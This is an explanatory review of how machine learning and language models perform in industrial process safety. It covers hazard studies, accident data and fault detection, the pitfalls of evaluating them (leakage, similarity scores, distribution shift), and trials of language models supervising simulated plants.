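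Tamascelli used simulated fires to train a model that predicts how long a storage tank will survive a fire outside it. The inputs include the tank's dimensions, how full it is, the heat reaching it and the performance of protective measures such as water sprays. Without protection, tanks survived for 269 seconds on average, and the model's typical error was under 2 seconds. With protection, the average was 645 seconds and the typical error was 71 seconds.

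These errors measure how closely the model matches the simulator. Because the simulator simplifies the physics, the model could match it closely and still be wrong about real fires. Simulations can show how an accident would unfold, but not how often it would start, because the analyst chooses how many accidents of each kind to run.

The simulator also contains only the faults programmed into it. Tamascelli's method for recognising the cause of an alarm flood was more than 77% accurate on four of six simulated faults and less accurate on the other two. It could not have identified any fault outside those six.

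### Finding shutdown events in 10,928 nuclear reports

Language models can extract data that companies already have but cannot easily count. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so analysts doing a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) need to know how often stations lose cooling or electrical power during a shutdown. They traditionally find these events by reading reports one at a time.

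Xian, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Knowledge-Informed Large Language Model Framework for U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*, automated the search for reports of shutdown events in two stages. Analysts had identified 212 of the 10,928 reports from 1991 to 2021 as describing relevant shutdown events. For the first stage, two senior nuclear researchers wrote 44 patterns of words and phrases, such as "loss of shutdown cooling". A program counted how often each pattern appeared in each report, and a simple statistical model used the counts to flag reports that might describe a shutdown event.

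The test set had 3,279 reports, including 58 shutdown events. The first stage caught 51 of them and missed 7. It also flagged 127 other reports, so an analyst would read 178 reports instead of 3,279.

The second stage used BERT, an early and fairly small language model, to sort events by type. Xian and colleagues merged two types of cooling failure because even nuclear experts could not agree on the difference. They also dropped loss of coolant (13 events) and loss of cooling to the spent fuel pool (6 events) because there were too few examples to learn from. They report an accuracy of 93.4%, but this includes 314 reports that were not shutdown events, all of which the model classified correctly. It chose the correct type for 164 of the 193 real events, or 85%. If errors in the two stages are independent, about three quarters of real events would pass the first stage and get the right type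 in the second.

That may be good enough for common events. Missing 7 of 58 lowers the estimated frequency by 12%, which is small compared with the tenfold ranges that nuclear analysts already accept. The omitted types are a bigger problem, because an analyst who relied on the second stage would count no losses of coolant. Newer language models need far fewer examples and would probably do better, although they would still have to work with labels that experts disagree on.

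Xian and colleagues tested the system on the same collection of reports they used to build it. Orviz-Martínez, Pérez-Santín and López-Sánchez (2025), in *New Trends in the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Natural Language Processing*, discuss 126 studies of AI in workplace safety and find that limited testing on outside data still hinders the field.

### Predicting how many people an accident will kill

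Tamascelli, Solini and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from major accidents*, tried to predict the severity of accidents from MHIDAS, a British database of more than 8,900 incidents with hazardous materials. They trained three models on 7,100 incidents and tested them on 1,872. The models used 14 inputs for each incident, including the substance, the quantity released, the equipment, the cause and the ignition source. They predicted whether the incident killed no one, 1 to 10 people, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, or more.

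The models had little data on the worst accidents. The test set contained only 7 accidents with 100 to 1,000 deaths, and the two better models in this category found 2 of them. A model that never predicted this category would have been right about 99.6% of the time, so accuracy is of little use as a measure here.

With a probability threshold of 50%, one model identified only 3% of accidents with 1 to 10 deaths. Lowering the threshold to 1.1% raised that share to 91%, and 29% of the model's positive predictions were then correct. Tamascelli and colleagues argue that missing a deadly accident is worse than raising a false alarm. But they seem to have chosen the threshold using the test accidents, so the model may perform worse on new ones.

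Two oil pipeline leaks show that accident records can lack the information a model needs to identify deadly accidents. Both leaks killed between 1 and 10 people, and their records were nearly identical except that one leak caught fire. The model identified only the leak that caught fire as deadly. Of the 112 similar leaks without ignition in the training data, only two had killed anyone, and both were sabotage. Nothing in the other leak's record explained why people had died.

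In *Learning From Major Accidents*, a follow-up study, Tamascelli, Paltrinieri and Cozzani (2023) trained models on MHIDAS and applied them to a smaller specialised database. They concluded that some of what the models learned carries over to other types of accident, which would reduce the need for new data.

However, these models predict the severity of an accident that has already begun. Their inputs even include the number of people evacuated. They cannot estimate how often the tank will overflow, because MHIDAS does not include tanks that never overflowed.

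The database would also be an unreliable source for the probability that a spill from the tank ignites. MHIDAS drew on public sources such as newspapers and journals, which are more likely to cover a fire than a spill that didn't ignite. Suppose 10 out of 100 spills ignite, and the press reports all 10 fires but only 10 of the other 90 spills. In the database, half of all spills will appear to ignite.

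### What the tank's owner could learn

The component failures in the tank example are within reach of ordinary records, but the accident frequency is not:

| Quantity | Value used | Can records supply it? | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level control failures | 0.1 a year | Yes, from a few hundred similar tanks | Every stuck gauge, even if nothing spilled |
| Operator misses the alarm | 1 in 10 | Yes for routine alarms, but not for a rare emergency | Alarm logs that include what the operator did |
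| Trip fails | 1 in 100 | Yes, from several hundred tests of similar trips | Results noted before anyone cleans or repairs the trip |
| Layers fail together | Assumed not to | Only if the dependence is strong | The state of the gauge, alarm and trip in every incident |
| Spill ignites | 3 in 10 | Poorly | Spills that did not ignite, with their size and the weather |
| Tank overflows | 1 in 10,000 a year | No, except by calculation | About 30,000 tank-years of complete records |

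Owners could test the frequency in the last row by pooling their records. A shared register of 5,000 tanks would reach 30,000 tank-years in six years, if the owners reported every overfill and the number of tanks in service. If the calculated frequency were right, the register would contain about three overfills by then. Thirty overfills would show that the calculated frequency was about ten times too low on average, although each owner would still need local inspections and test results to find out whether a particular tank was one of those with a higher risk.

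## Whether language models find the hazards that matter

A shared register would show that tanks overflow more often than calculated, but only after several had overflowed. A hazard study is meant to find the missing cause before any tank overflows. Advocates of drafting these studies with language models expect them to find hazards that teams overlook, while sceptics expect them to list familiar hazards and little that is specific to the plant. Since 2023, researchers have tested models on a plant diagram, laboratories, cars, household products and a nuclear station. Scores range from below 20% to above 90%, largely because the tests measure different things.

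### Three ways to score a hazard list

Suppose a fuel depot has 20 real hazards and a model proposes 40, of which 12 are real. The list's validity (the share of proposed hazards that are real) is 30%, and its coverage (the share of real hazards it includes) is 60%. Machine learning researchers call these measures precision and recall. Low validity mostly wastes reviewers' time, whereas low coverage leaves hazards without safeguards.

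Neither figure accounts for how serious the missing hazards are. In the tank example, the fire frequency is ten times higher if a stuck gauge causes every failure of the level control and also silences the alarm. A list that omitted only the shared gauge from the depot's 20 hazards would have 95% coverage but miss nine tenths of the tank's fire risk.

### Four models and one plant diagram

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee and colleagues tested whether a model could carry out a whole HAZOP alone. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same piping and instrumentation diagram and prompt. The models produced worksheets dozens of pages long, which the researchers compared with one prepared by experts. The results were published in February 2026, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024.

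| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the experts' worksheet (F1) | Above 86% for all four models |
| Scenarios that were valid | 19% to 37% |
| Most scenarios per worksheet | 34.3 (Gemini) |
| Most safeguards per deviation | 1.79 (Gemini) |
| Lowest cost per worksheet | $0.011 (Llama) |

If Gemini's validity was in that range, between 6 and 13 of its 34 scenarios were valid. The cost of about a cent per worksheet also excludes the review. Reviewing 34 scenarios at three minutes each would add $170 if the engineer costs $100 an hour.

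The high similarity and the low validity are compatible. An F1 score for text combines *P*, the share of the draft that matches the reference, with *R*, the share of the reference that matches the draft:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the experts wrote "The outlet valve fails closed and the tank overflows" and a model wrote "The inlet valve fails closed and the tank overflows", eight of the nine words would match, giving a word-by-word F1 of 89%. But the model's scenario is impossible, because closing the inlet stops the filling. Software that compares meanings instead of words handles synonyms better, but it can still score this pair highly, since "inlet" and "outlet" appear in similar contexts. Two worksheets for the same plant will also share guide words, equipment names and stock phrases, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

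Similarity scores are just as insensitive to omissions. If a draft reproduced 33 of 34 equally long rows exactly and left out the last, its F1 would be 98.5%, even if the missing row was the one about the shared gauge. So although an F1 above 86% is good evidence that a draft reads like a HAZOP worksheet, it does little to show that a plant could rely on the draft.

Most of the draft's safeguards were procedural, meaning instructions, training and checks. In the tank example, a new checklist and a training course would both depend on the operator who already misses 1 alarm in 10, whereas an automatic trip with its own sensor cuts the overfill frequency a hundredfold. A team that accepted the draft's safeguards could therefore get very little extra protection from a longer list of precautions.

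Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, attributes the 19% to 37% range to Qi, whose work describes a different experiment. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT for STPA on a car's automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand.

### Validity in other kinds of study

Qi and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT without human intervention may be inadequate for STPA because it is unreliable. Siddique cites a later study by Charalampidou and colleagues in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed. This figure is hard to compare with the HAZOP result, which looks worse, because unsafe control actions follow a fixed pattern and an entry that needs correction may still point to a real danger.

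Some weaknesses appear only when one step depends on another. Kaya and colleagues tested ChatGPT and Gemini on STPA and on FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, which traces how ordinary variations in linked activities can combine to cause an accident. Neither model followed up properly on its own earlier answers. In STPA, this could mean identifying a late trip as unsafe and then never working out what might delay it. In *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?* (2025), Sujan, Slater and Crumpton instead had people prompt the models interactively. A person steering the conversation can make sure that earlier answers are followed up, but a good result is then partly that person's work.

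Collier, Gruss and Abrahams, in *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, chose six household products with a history of recalls, including fire extinguishers, window blinds and bath toys. On 4 November 2023 they had ChatGPT 3.5 list each product's failure modes, fill in an FMEA table and suggest precautions. Product safety professionals who rated the output preferred its brainstorming and found its guidance too generic and occasionally outlandish.

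The prompts named only a type of product, which made generic answers likely. *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (2026) instead starts from a system's architecture diagrams, which give the model specific components and signals to analyse, and people validate the result. Collier and colleagues also had access to real dangers in the American recall database, which held 8,753 recalls. They could have measured coverage by checking how many of the faults behind those recalls appeared in ChatGPT's tables, since the professionals' ratings mostly measured quality.

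Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, tested a much newer model on human reliability analysis. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote two accident scenarios in which a steam generator tube ruptures at a nuclear station. One was straightforward, and the other added equipment failures and a smaller crew. The model then analysed the operators' tasks with IDHEAS-ECA, a method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and two experts in that method reviewed the analysis.

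The scenarios were technically coherent, although some of the pressure settings may have come from different plant designs. The analysis identified six ways operators could fail. The experts called these "not incorrect", but objected to how the model had divided them. Cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure affect each other, so analysts usually treat them as one task, and two other entries were already part of that task. If an analyst gave each of these four entries an error probability of 1 in 100 and added them, the total would be about 4 in 100 for what might be a single task with an error probability of 1 in 100.

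The model also left out the narrative and task analysis that the method requires, and it named the dominant failure modes before anyone had calculated a probability. The content was mostly sound but the form was wrong, which is nearly the reverse of the HAZOP result. Errors of form are probably easier to correct, for example by making the model fill in the method's worksheet. But the model wrote the accident scenarios it analysed, so the test could not show whether it would identify an operator's task specific to a real station.

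Human experts make invalid entries too. *Beyond Words* (2024) compared people with language models on security risk analysis. It counted a hallucination when an analyst named a threat or vulnerability missing from an official list, or used one in place of another. By that standard, the human experts hallucinated in about half of the scenarios on average, and models that could search reference documents hallucinated least often. Security threats differ from process hazards, but the 19% to 37% validity in Lee and colleagues' study would be easier to interpret if they had also scored a second human team.

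### How many real hazards the models find

Coverage matters more for safety, but fewer studies measure it. McCoy and Chung measured it for the rule-based program HAZID in 2001, but there is no equally clear figure for a language model applied to a whole process plant. Fulford and colleagues had experts review the coverage of their HAZOP of a portable water plant, but their December 2025 abstract gives no figures.

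*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct measurement. It gave models 404 realistic laboratory scenarios and scored how much of a reference list of hazards each answer included. The best score was 68%. The models did best on the most common hazards, averaging 70%, and worst on improper operation, averaging 53%. That gap is worrying for process plants, because errors in operation and maintenance are often specific to a site, like the missing padlock at Buncefield.

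GPT-4o-mini got the top score partly by writing more. When Zhou and colleagues limited every answer to 3, 5 or 10 hazards, the larger GPT-4o consistently beat GPT-4o-mini. A coverage score therefore means little without the length of the list, because a model could score well by naming every hazard in a textbook, which would not help a team.

Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, measured this trade-off on an early step of STPA. They asked Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5, GPT-4o and a Qwen model to list all the sensors or actuators described in patents, then merged the answers to several differently worded queries. Their averages are below, with the last two columns worked out for a system with 20 real components:

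| Method | Coverage | Validity | Components found | Entries to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 66% | 57% | 13 | 23 |
| Four queries merged | 92% | 17% | 18 | 109 |
| With four rounds of checking by the model | 81% | 74% | 16 | 22 |

Merging four answers found five more components but made the list almost five times as long. Some of the extra entries were different names for the same part. Checking removed most of the unwanted entries and kept some of the five components, which suggests that a model can improve both scores by proposing first and checking afterwards.

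The same figures also show that repeating a query has limits. If each query missed 34% of the components independently, all four would miss only about 1.4% of them. All four missed 8%, so the queries tended to miss the same components. Asking a model for more hazards has the same limitation, because a hazard that is obscure in one run is likely to be obscure in the next. Hazards can also be harder to find than sensors, because a sensor appears in the document but a plant's drawings may contain no trace of an important hazard.

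Results do differ between runs and models, however. Siddique reports that a 2026 study found significant variability between categories of hazard, but gives no figures. Siddique's text credits the study to Bharadwaj, while the reference list credits it to Dokas. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) ran an STPA tool with models from five vendors and got between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Differences between the systems may account for some of that range. The tool creates a slot for each combination of a control action and a way it could be unsafe, so the model cannot skip a combination. If the model leaves out a controller, though, the tool creates no slots for it.

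In an early test by Tetteh and colleagues, a version of the tool appeared to jump to full coverage of a set of safety principles, but the jump did not recur when they repeated the test with fixed settings. A company that tries a model once on one plant could easily get a result that is better or worse than the model's usual performance.

### The trouble with a reference worksheet

To measure validity or coverage, researchers need to know which hazards are real. They usually rely on a list written by experts, as Lee and colleagues did. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models* (Seldon, 2025) likewise compares model-written hazard analyses and safety goals with those of experienced engineers.

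The two British defence contractors described earlier show how much this can distort the scores. Halfway through, one had listed 33 hazards and the other 45, with only 22 in common. If the shorter list were the reference, the longer one would score 49% for validity and 67% for coverage. By the end, either list would have scored over 85% against the other. A model's 68% could therefore reflect missed hazards, an incomplete reference or both.

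Errors in the reference can bias the score. If the model finds a valid hazard that the experts overlooked, the hazard counts against it, although finding such hazards is the main safety argument for using a model. Researchers can reduce this problem by having experts judge each extra row on its merits. A hazard that both the experts and the model missed does not affect the score, and it goes unnoticed until something goes wrong at the plant.

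Siddique argues that two further problems are permanent. The first is that the right rating can depend on the setting. The same unexpected movement of a robot arm is minor in a supervised factory cell and critical in the home of someone with dementia. The second is that five experienced engineers will draw five different fault trees for the same system. This disagreement is a good reason to use several references and report how much the results vary between them. Testing is still useful because some errors are wrong whichever reference is used, such as a fault tree in which a closed inlet valve causes a tank to overfill.

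The rule for matching two lists can change the result. The first version of Tetteh and colleagues' tool compared entries by their labels and reported total disagreement between models that had given the same controllers different names. Matching by meaning later raised the measured agreement by 43 to 61 percentage points over matching by shared words. But a loose rule can overstate agreement by matching "tank overflows" to an overflow with a different cause.

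### Serious hazards rated as harmless

None of these tests weights missed hazards by the harm they could do. The closest evidence concerns hazards that a model was given and underrated. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from safety workshops in the car industry, all about a vehicle that accelerates when it should not. In September 2026 they reported results for nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of them.

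Each model had to describe the hazard and then rate its severity, how often the driving situation arises and whether the driver could avoid harm. The industry's standard, ISO 26262, converts these ratings into a class from A to D, with D the most demanding, or "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough. GPT-5.5 had the best score, 0.261 on a version of F1 that weights rare and common classes equally, and chose the right class in 42% of cases. A crude program that used only a few facts, such as the distance and difference in speed between vehicles, scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

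Across all nine models, 15% of the cases that belonged in classes A to C received a QM rating. When prompted to write out their reasoning first, the models gave that rating to 41% of these cases, and to nearly as large a share of those in class C, the most serious class in the data. A company that trusted the second set of ratings would take no special precautions in two out of five cases that needed them, much as if those hazards had been left off the list.

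Wu and colleagues describe the models' hazard descriptions as plausible, and the models nearly always identified the people at risk. But the best score for reproducing the chain of events in its context was only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, a model left out that the road ran downhill, which affects how easily a driver can stop. The paper's summary of that scenario doesn't mention a slope either, so the low score may partly reflect details that only the experts knew. The experts' ratings were fairly consistent, with the two engineers who reviewed each case agreeing on about 90% of the entries, but they were checking existing answers, which makes agreement easier.

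Giving a language model the rules helps when the answer follows from them. Engineers set a required performance level, from a to e, for the safety controls on industrial machinery, based on the severity of a possible injury, people's exposure to the danger and their chance of avoiding it. With these rules in the prompt, six models from 2025, including GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, were almost perfect on hazards worded in the style of the standards and stayed reliable on engineers' own descriptions. Without the rules, step-by-step reasoning made the models' chosen levels erratic and often too high.

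In the car tests, ordinary code converted the three ratings into a class, so the remaining errors were misjudgements about the road, the speeds and the driver. Similarly, a model can apply the tank owner's risk matrix correctly once it knows that the alarm shares the gauge, but it cannot learn that from the matrix.

Iyenghar (2025), in *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, tested ChatGPT on four machinery cases. ChatGPT's answers fully agreed with the reference answers only after an expert gave it feedback. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. An expert who already knows the answer can likewise supply a fact the model missed, so the final agreement is weak evidence about what the model would have found by itself.

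### What the older scores mean in late 2026

Most of these results describe models that their makers have since replaced:

| Test | Newest models tested | Validity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collier and colleagues | ChatGPT 3.5, tested in 2023 | Mixed expert ratings | No figure |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o and others | 19% to 37% | No separate figure |
| Zhou and colleagues | o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and others | No figure | Up to 68% |
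| Chen and Fleming | Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and others | 17% to 74% | 66% to 92%, of components |
| Hildebrandt and Arigi | Claude Opus 4.1 | Sound content, wrong method | No figure |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.5 and others | Right risk class in up to 53% of cases | No figure |

Nobody appears to have repeated the HAZOP experiment with a model from late 2026. The experiment's range of 19% to 37% comes from an earlier generation of models, tested with one prompt and one diagram. A current model might do far better on the same diagram.

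There is some evidence that a stronger model would find more. Tetteh and colleagues had their tool analyse its own design and counted how many of 29 safety principles for such tools the analysis recovered. A pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 26, and a weaker pair recovered 15. The count relied on patterns of words, so it shares some of the faults of similarity scores, but both pairs were given the same test.

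Results on other tasks are less encouraging. Newer models did not consistently beat older ones at finding laboratory hazards, and GPT-5.5 still chose the wrong risk class in most of the car cases. Current models have probably improved more at proposing hazards than at judging which ones are serious at a particular site. That judgment is difficult partly because nobody has given the models the relevant facts.

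### A trial on plants with known incidents

Researchers could judge hazard studies against later events instead of the imperfect reference. They would collect the drawings, procedures and hazard studies of perhaps 100 plants from ten years ago, and a record of every accident and serious near miss since. A model would produce a new study of each plant from the old documents. An assistant would then rewrite the rows of the old and new studies in one style, so the judges could not tell which came from the model.

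The judges should count a row as predicting an incident only if it includes both the failure that started the incident and the safeguard that did not work. "Tank overflows" alone should not count as predicting Buncefield. Other experts, who had seen neither study, would rate how much harm each incident could have done.

Past incidents can be used to measure how many known hazards a model finds, but they are a poor test of whether the hazards it generates are valid. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) scores generated accidents by their similarity to events in a voluntary aviation reporting system. It acknowledges that this penalises plausible accidents that have not happened yet, and that the reports under-represent catastrophes. Blinded experts should therefore judge the generated hazards that match no incident.

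The trial would have to exclude famous accidents, because a model that lists a stuck gauge and a disabled switch may be repeating published accounts of Buncefield. The researchers would need incidents that companies never published, or ones that happened after the model's training data ended. Because of liability, companies rarely release such records, and Liang and Sin did not validate their own drafts directly, citing the shortage of industrial HAZOPs.

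The other obstacle is the small number of accidents. At the rate in Taylor's review (82 major accidents at 105 plants in 36 years), 100 plants would have about 22 in ten years. If a model listed half of those, the 95% margin of error would be roughly 21 percentage points, too wide to distinguish a good model from a mediocre one. With 200 serious near misses, the margin would shrink to 7 points. The most useful result would be the number of serious incidents that appear only in the model's study, because those are the hazards the original teams would have added by using the model.

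## Whether plant models stay accurate outside their training data

A model that monitors a plant is trained on past data, but the plant changes as the company buys different raw materials, technicians replace instruments and equipment wears out. Supporters of continuously updated risk figures expect their models to stay accurate through such changes, or a monitor to warn them when accuracy falls. Sceptics expect the models to make errors that nobody notices. Published accuracy scores often cannot resolve this disagreement, because many researchers test a model on data that closely resemble its training data.

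### The Tennessee Eastman process

Researchers who study fault detection in chemical plants mostly use the same test case, a simulated plant called the Tennessee Eastman process, which Downs and Vogel introduced in 1993. Its five main units are a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper. Four raw materials react to form two products and a by-product. The reactions give off heat, and the plant is unstable without automatic control. The simulator reports 52 quantities, of which 41 are measurements and 11 are valve positions or flow settings.

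*Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) uses a common version of the data, with 500 fault-free runs and 500 runs of each of 20 faults. Each test run lasts 48 simulated hours, and in the faulty runs the fault begins after eight hours.

| Faults | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | A sudden change, such as the loss of a feed or warmer cooling water |
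| 8 to 12 | Random variation in a feed or in the cooling water |
| 13 | A slow drift in the speed of the reactions |
| 14 and 15 | A cooling-water valve sticks |
| 16 to 20 | The benchmark does not disclose the cause |

A neural network trained on fault-free runs averaged 0.77 at separating faulty readings from normal ones by anomaly score, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. It scored 0.93 on fault 12, but between 0.50 and 0.54 on faults 3, 9 and 15.

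Faults 3 and 9 change the temperature of one feed, and fault 15 makes the condenser's cooling-water valve stick. The control system compensates for the change in fault 3 immediately, according to *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), so the plant stays in its normal range. Controllers can mask more serious faults too. If the storage tank's outlet valve leaks, the level control lets in more petrol and the level looks normal. The evidence of the leak is then in how the readings relate to each other, and *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) uses these relationships to look for masked faults.

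Most studies leave these three faults out. Omitting them raises Ammar Khodja and colleagues' average from 0.77 to 0.82 with no change to the model, so a reader comparing two scores needs to know which faults each one covers. The faults can sometimes be detected. In *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025), a standard linear method missed small versions of faults 3, 4 and 9, but methods that allow for curved relationships detected them.

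Ammar Khodja and colleagues also examined what their network had learned. They listed 22 pairs of instruments and valves that the plant's design connects, such as a level and the valve that controls it. Only 2 of the 50 pairs to which the network gave most weight were on the list, whereas simple correlation found 7. A network can therefore detect faults without learning how the plant is connected, which is a reason to doubt that it would do as well once the plant ran differently.

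### How test data leak into training

Data leakage means that information from the test data reaches a model during training. It happens easily with plant readings, because researchers usually cut a long recording into short overlapping windows. If each window contains L readings and starts s readings after the previous one, neighbouring windows share this fraction of their data:

(L − s) / L

*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) calculates that windows of 700 readings overlap by 99.86% when they start one reading apart. If researchers shuffle these windows and set some aside for testing, nearly every test window has a near-copy in the training set, and the model can score well by matching the two. In 14 matched pairs of experiments, starting windows 100 readings apart instead of 2 lowered precision by a median of 0.256 on a scale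 from 0 to 1. Part of that fall came from having fewer windows to train on.

*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025) avoids this complication in its tests on machine bearings by changing only the test set.

Dividing the data before cutting it into windows prevents copying between the training and test sets. Ammar Khodja and colleagues put 400 complete fault-free runs in the training set and another 100 in the set used to check progress. Where there is only one long recording, *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) recommends first cutting it into separate blocks and assigning each block to only one set. However, the test data still come from the same plant and operating conditions as the training data.

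### Ordinary changes at a plant

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets in use. Take the earlier model of the storage tank, which expects the level to rise 20 centimetres in ten minutes and is normally right to within about 2 centimetres. These everyday events would affect it differently:

| Event | Effect on the readings | Likely result |
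|---|---|---|
| The depot stores a fuel 12% denser, and the gauge works out the level from pressure | A rise of 20 cm reads as 22.4 cm | False alarms |
| A new flow meter reads 15% high | The model expects 23 cm and the gauge shows 20 cm | False alarms at every filling |
| Filling restarts after maintenance with an empty pipe | Petrol passes the meter before any reaches the tank | An alarm that staff learn to ignore at start-up |
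| A leak loses 1% of the incoming petrol | The level rises 19.8 cm | No alarm |

The alarm responds to the harmless changes but misses the dangerous leak. Engineers could retrain the model every month on recent fillings to account for the new fuel and the new meter, but the model would then also treat a slowly growing leak as normal. The monitor proposed earlier, which compares new data with the training data, would probably also flag the new flow meter and miss the leak, since 19.8 centimetres is an ordinary reading. A technician may know that someone changed the meter on Tuesday, which the readings alone don't show.

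Ammar Khodja and colleagues describe a related problem in plants that deliberately change their operating conditions. A single model's limits must cover every normal condition, which makes them too wide to catch moderate faults. They propose separate, narrower limits for each condition and for the transitions between them, but have so far tested only the basic network, under fixed conditions.

The Tennessee Eastman process can also run in six modes. *Benchmarking Domain Adaptation for Chemical Processes on the Tennessee Eastman Process* (2023) warns that a model trained on five of them may not work on the sixth. In *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026), models not adapted to the mode they were tested on classified the process as healthy or as having one of 28 faults. Their accuracy ranged from 67% to 89% depending on the mode. Some of that gap may arise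 because the faults are harder to tell apart in some modes.

### A leak detector at unfamiliar flow rates

Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues measured the loss more directly in *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection* (November 2026), which re-examined a leak detector from their own research programme. They used a six-metre loop of pipe carrying air and water, with two small holes that they could open. The model used about five seconds of pressure readings to detect whether there was no leak, one leak or two. The data covered 15 combinations of air and water speed.

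In the original test, the model was trained on the first part of each recording and tested on the rest, so every flow condition appeared in both the training and test data. Suleiman and colleagues instead left one condition at a time out of the training data and tested the model on it.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Familiar flow conditions, with the flow speeds as inputs | 93.3% |
| Unfamiliar condition, with the flow speeds as inputs | 62.6% |
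| Unfamiliar condition, pressure readings only | 59.1% |

Guessing would be right about a third of the time. Most of the loss came from the change in flow condition, and giving the model the flow speeds recovered only 3.5 points. Every other type of model tested also lost accuracy.

In the last test, the model missed 10.2% of the leaks and raised a false alarm in 34.1% of the windows without a leak. At that rate, a detector that checked a new five-second window all day would produce nearly 5,900 false alarms. Operators would switch it off, so this failure is less dangerous than a silent one, but the company would still lose the protection it expected from the detector.

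Accuracy may not fall by the same amount on a real pipeline. There was only one 30-second recording for each combination of flow and leak, so the model could have mistaken some other difference between recordings for a leak. More varied training data might reduce the loss. Accuracy was 50.9% with only the nine conditions in the original study and 59.1% with all 15, although the two figures come from different test sets. An independent set of acoustic recordings from a gas pipeline showed a similar fall, to near the level of guessing.

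### Language models in a plant upset

A general-purpose language model is not fitted to one plant's readings, so its broad knowledge might help where a specialised model fails. The 2026 tests, all on simulators or invented readings, gave mixed results.

Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, gave seven language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, a numerical summary of 150 Tennessee Eastman runs. On average, they identified the condition correctly 65% of the time. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method fitted to other runs, was right 83% of the time. When the language models also received the regression's answer, their accuracy rose to 77%, so a plant would have done better to use the regression alone. In 295 cases, the regression was right and a language model's first answer was wrong. The models still gave a wrong answer in 140 of these cases after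 receiving the regression's answer.

Kim ran the main test at a low reasoning setting. A higher setting improved four of the models by about 5 points when they worked alone. The regression also benefited from being trained and tested on runs from the same simulator, an advantage it might lose at a real plant.

Acting on a fault is harder than naming it. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, simulated a plant that makes acetone and let a language model change its settings or start spare pumps. The model could not bypass the safety trips. Ten scenarios had one fault and ten had two or three. Without a language model, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20. The researchers tried several ways of checking each action before it took effect, and the number of stops in one set of tests was:

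| Model | No check | Second call to the same model | Simulation of the action | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 |

Most of the benefit came from simple actions such as starting a spare pump. Nearly every set-up failed in seven scenarios, five of which had more than one fault. This does not prove that the models handle combined faults poorly, since four of the seven scenarios involved a loss of cooling that no single permitted action could have fixed.

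In the most worrying case, the only fault was a leaking drum. GPT-5 nano, with no check on its actions, lowered the drum's target level. This drew out even more liquid, and the plant stopped 23 minutes into the run instead of 46.

Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination once, on small models, so differences of one or two stops mean little. The simulation used for checking was a perfect copy of the plant, and the plant's clock stopped while the model worked. In the quickest scenario, the plant tripped about seven minutes after the fault began, and the slowest set-up took nearly that long on average to make one decision.

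In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) put stronger models in charge of the Tennessee Eastman process. Claude Sonnet-5 at two reasoning settings, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each supervised 39 episodes, and the plant tripped in 3 of these 156 episodes. With only basic automatic control, it tripped in 15 of 39. With its full conventional control system, the plant had no trips in the same 39 episodes and made more product than under any of the language models.

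The models also acted in 40 of the 60 episodes where the right response was to do nothing. In one of those 40, GLM-5.2 responded to a disturbance that would have settled by itself. Each of its five actions passed a six-hour simulation, but together they drained the stripper until the plant tripped. The models' final diagnosis was correct in 60% of all episodes, and they sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis.

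Sonnet-5's performance also depended on the information it was given. When its summary listed the product's target and actual composition separately, the model left an error of 13.6 percentage points uncorrected in one scenario. After Alhazmi added the difference between the two to the summary, the error fell to 0.2 percentage points. The models also had access to simulations that no real control room could provide, because they started from the plant's exact state and included the disturbance under way.

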